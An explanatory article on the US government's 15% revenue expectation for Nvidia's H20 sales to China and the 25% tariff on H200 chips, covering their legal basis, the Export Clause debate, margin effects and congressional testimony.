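When the US government let Nvidia resume selling restricted chips to China, it asked for part of the money. In August 2025 the Trump administration said it expected 15% of the revenue from H20 sales in return for licenses, but it never turned this into a rule, and Nvidia's top lawyer says he refused to pay it. For the H200, the administration set the share at 25% and made it a tariff on every chip Nvidia ships under the licenses, due when the chips enter the United States on their way to China.

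### The 15% claim on the H20

On the call of 27 August 2025, Kress told investors that the government had expressed an "expectation" of receiving 15%, but that it "has not published a regulation codifying such requirement" (Gordon, 2025, *Nvidia still isn’t sure if it can sell chips to China*). Fortune (2025) also highlighted the second statement. Kress was more careful than many reports, which treated the 15% as a settled deal. *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026) still describes Nvidia and AMD as having agreed to it.

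The difference between a regulation and an expectation voiced by officials matters to a finance chief because she has to decide whether to record a demand as a cost. US accounting rules require a company to record a liability when a loss is probable and the company can estimate it. A regulation would normally specify the rate, the sales it applies to and the payment date, while an expectation leaves most of that open, along with what happens to a company that refuses.

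Kress also had reasons to avoid a plainer statement. If she had told investors that Nvidia owed 15%, she would have conceded a debt that no published rule imposed, and shareholders could have asked why the company was agreeing to pay it. But she might have antagonized the government, which grants Nvidia's licenses, by saying that the company owed nothing.

Nvidia was blunter in its quarterly filing, warning that any request for a percentage of revenue "may subject us to litigation, increase our costs, and harm our competitive position", Gordon reported. It added that competitors outside such arrangements would benefit. A Chinese chipmaker selling at home pays Washington nothing, while Nvidia would have to charge more or keep less of the price.

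In December 2026 Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, gave Congress a fuller account under oath (Gooding, *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony*, 2026). He said he had told the administration that Nvidia would not pay the 15% because he saw no legal basis for it (News Made Clear, *Nvidia lawyer told Congress company would not pay 15% of H20 sales*, 2026). Kress's wording is consistent with his account, but if he had already refused when she spoke, she left out the fact investors would most have wanted to know.

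Kress thought H20 sales of $2 billion to $5 billion were possible in the following quarter, and 15% of that would have been $0.3 billion to $0.75 billion. But Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of the annual report for fiscal 2026, puts H20 revenue under the licenses at only about $60 million, 15% of which is about $9 million. The company mentions no payment to the government where it describes those sales. Together with Teter's testimony, this suggests that Nvidia paid nothing on the H20.

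### How the 25% became a tariff

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and AMD its comparable MI325X, in exchange for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra. Huang described the bargaining to lawmakers a year later. He said Trump "started at 50 percent" and that he suggested 15% before accepting 25%. Nvidia's general counsel had considered a 15% share unlawful when it applied to the H20.

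Two government documents put the policy into effect in January 2026. Neither presents the money as a fee for an export license.

The first is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. BIS had previously presumed that it would deny a license to export a chip as powerful as the H200 to China. It now considers each application on its merits if the chip stays below a limit on processing performance and another on memory bandwidth. Among other things, the exporter has to certify that:

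- the exports will not delay any order from a US customer, or divert factory capacity from chips of the same or a more advanced type for US users;
- shipments to China and Macau will be no more than half of what it ships of that product for use in the United States;
- the recipient will screen its own customers and prevent unauthorized remote access;
- an independent laboratory will test the chips in the United States before export.

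BIS does not list payment as a condition in its summary of the rule, but the testing condition makes payment possible. Nvidia's supply chain is mainly in Asia, so without the testing, the chips would have no reason to pass through the United States on their way to China. Nvidia cannot easily avoid this detour, because BIS still presumes that it will deny licenses for shipments from other countries, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

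Trump signed the second document, Proclamation 11002, on 14 January. Published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), it imposes a 25% duty on certain advanced chips that enter the country from 15 January. It exempts chips for US data centers, repairs, research, startups, consumer and industrial products, and the public sector, and lets the Commerce Secretary exempt other uses that strengthen the US supply chain. Chips that enter the US only for testing before going on to China fit none of the named exemptions.

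Importers can often reclaim duty on goods they re-export, a refund known as drawback, but the proclamation rules this out. The text never mentions China, but Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the tariff has the same performance thresholds as the licensing rule. *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, by the law firm White & Case, describes the tariff as one on chips "not intended for use in the United States".

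### Is it legal?

The 15% claim had no obvious basis in any statute. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which BIS licenses exports, bars fees for submitting, processing or considering a license application. A share of later sales is arguably not such a fee, but that reading would let BIS charge any amount for a license if it collected the money after the sale. Even under that reading, the government would still need a law that lets it collect the money, which Teter said was missing. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said in August 2025 that the Commerce Department was still working out the legality of the arrangement.

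The better-known objection is that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Article I provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." Peter Harrell, a lawyer who worked on international economics in the Biden White House, argued in August 2025 that this clause flatly forbids the administration's proposal. The Supreme Court has enforced the clause strictly. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), it struck down a harbor charge on exporters because the charge depended on the value of the cargo rather than on the services the exporter used. A percentage of revenue also depends on the value of the goods sold rather than on services the exporter uses.

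The Constitution's ban on taxing goods exported "from any State" may not apply to an H20 that goes straight from a factory in Asia to a customer in China. The argument that Nvidia would be paying voluntarily under an agreement, and so not paying a tax, is weaker because the government can forbid the sale if the company refuses. The lack of a statute was probably the bigger problem for the 15% share.

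The tariff largely overcomes the statutory objections. Customs, not BIS, collects it, and it rests on section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. In *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976), the Supreme Court held that section 232 allows the president to charge fees on imports as well as limit their quantity.

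It is less clear whether the tariff escapes the ban on export taxes. It is formally a tax on imports, but the government requires the chips to enter the country, taxes them if they are going to leave again, exempts them if they stay for an approved use, and refuses a refund when they leave. In *Fairbank v. United States* (1901), the Supreme Court struck down a stamp tax on export shipping documents because it was in substance a tax on the exports themselves. Routing the chips through the United States also weakens the geographic argument against applying the ban, since an H200 sent from a US laboratory to China is plainly an export from a state.

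The recent testimony helps the tariff's critics. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told reporters about Teter's interview. He said Teter had warned Nvidia that there was no legal or constitutional basis for handing its profits directly to the government, and that the administration then devised the tariff instead. *Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Reveals Trump Negotiated Payment for China Chip Sales* (The Intellectualist, 2026) reports his account. The Intellectualist is a partisan newsletter and Meeks opposes the policy, but the timing is consistent with his account. Trump announced the 25% two weeks before the Commerce Secretary sent him the report that the proclamation cites as its justification.

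The tariff has a much stronger legal basis than the 15% share did, because the Commerce Department opened that investigation in April 2025, long before the H200 deal, and courts rarely question a president's findings on national security. It may never face a serious legal challenge, because Nvidia has the clearest right to bring one, and Huang told lawmakers that the chance to compete in China was "a big gift for us".

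### What the tariff does to Nvidia's margin

Suppose a chip sells for 100 and costs 30 to make, so the seller's gross margin is 70%. If the seller also pays a charge of 25, the margin falls to 45%.

On the call of 26 August 2026, Kress said that the licensed Hopper shipments were "dilutive to corporate gross margins" but gave no reason. Nvidia's overall margin that quarter was 75%. In the 10-Q it filed the same day, Nvidia counted tariffs as part of the cost of revenue and said it had been "unable to pass along any of the tariff to our customers". The filing does not connect the tariff to Kress's remark, but a cost of this size that Nvidia cannot recover must lower the margin on the chips.

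The tariff may not be the whole explanation. Even without a tariff, the chip in the illustration would lower a 75% average, and the H200, an old product, might earn less than Blackwell.

However, the filing also shows that Nvidia booked a $0.4 billion charge in the first half of fiscal 2027 for surplus H200 stock and purchase commitments, because demand had fallen. Any written-down chips it later sold would have had an unusually high margin. If the shipments to China came from that stock and still lowered Nvidia's average margin, the tariff was probably the main cause.

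The charge may also be smaller than 25% of revenue. Customs applies the duty to the value of the chips when they enter the United States, which may differ from the price the Chinese customer pays. If the importer in the illustration declared a value of 30, the duty would be 7.5 and the margin 62.5%. Huang and Trump negotiated over a share of the proceeds, but Nvidia did not explain in the August filing how it values the chips.

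If the declared value equals the sale price, the government's 25% share of the $2.4 billion in Hopper sales that Kress reported in November 2026 would be $0.6 billion. If Nvidia's margin was 45% on those sales and 75% on everything else, the Hopper sales would have lowered its overall margin by about 0.6 percentage points. That is small compared with the effect of memory prices, which Kress expected to help push the margin down to between 71% and 72% in the quarter ending in January 2027.

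### Evidence that Nvidia paid

In its 10-Q for the quarter to April 2026, before the first H200 sales, Nvidia said that any chips it shipped under the licenses "will be subject to a 25% tariff". By August it had made shipments, and it described the tariff as a cost it had been unable to pass on. This almost certainly means that Nvidia bore the duty on those chips. The company did not give a dollar amount, so the $0.6 billion is an estimate.

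The true figure could be higher because of the roughly 600,000 H200s that Reuters reported were waiting in Hong Kong in November. If those chips traveled under the licenses, they had to pass through the United States for testing, and the duty was due on entry whether or not Beijing later admitted them. Because the duty is not refunded on re-export, Nvidia may have paid it on chips that it has been unable to deliver. But Cameron puts total US approvals of H200 sales to Chinese companies at nearly 580,000, slightly fewer than the number reported in Hong Kong alone.

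### A model, or a price on security?

Gordon reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was presenting the 15% arrangement in August 2025 as a model for other companies that wanted to sell sensitive technology to China. The administration later extended the idea, first to the H200 and AMD's MI325X. Huang told lawmakers that Nvidia would "of course comply" if the government asked for the same 25% on its far more advanced Blackwell chips.

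Critics object that the government should not sell exceptions to a security rule. "Chip export controls aren't bargaining chips," Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House China committee, told the Associated Press in 2025. Geoffrey Gertz of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that the government should not have allowed the sale if the H20 was dangerous for China to have, and had no reason to penalize Nvidia if it wasn't.

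Nvidia apparently absorbs the charge, so Chinese companies pay the same price for the chips, and the charge doesn't protect security by reducing how many they buy. Any protection has to come from the other conditions, such as the volume cap and the screening of users.

House Republicans have raised doubts about those conditions too. Teter testified that BIS Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler sent him draft security conditions around early 2026, and that he passed them to Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps others, which suggested edits. He then presented the companies' position on a call with US agencies. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026) says that Chinese military companies "helped write" the conditions. This claim goes further than the testimony, which does not establish that BIS accepted any of the edits.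 Governments often consult the companies they regulate, but it is unusual to consult the buyers that a security rule is meant to constrain.

Ben Barringer, an analyst at the wealth manager Quilter Cheviot, said in August 2025 that 85% of the revenue was better than none. His point holds in the illustration, where the seller still makes 45 on each chip after the 25% charge but would make nothing under a ban. The argument for selling was even stronger for the H20, because Nvidia had already written off its unsold stock.

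Critics also worry that a government with a share of the sales will want more sales. At $0.6 billion a quarter the temptation is slight, since the federal government collects more than $5 trillion a year. Blackwell chips could increase it. If Nvidia sold $50 billion of them a year to China and paid the government 25%, the government would receive $12.5 billion, and tightening the controls later would have a visible cost to the Treasury.
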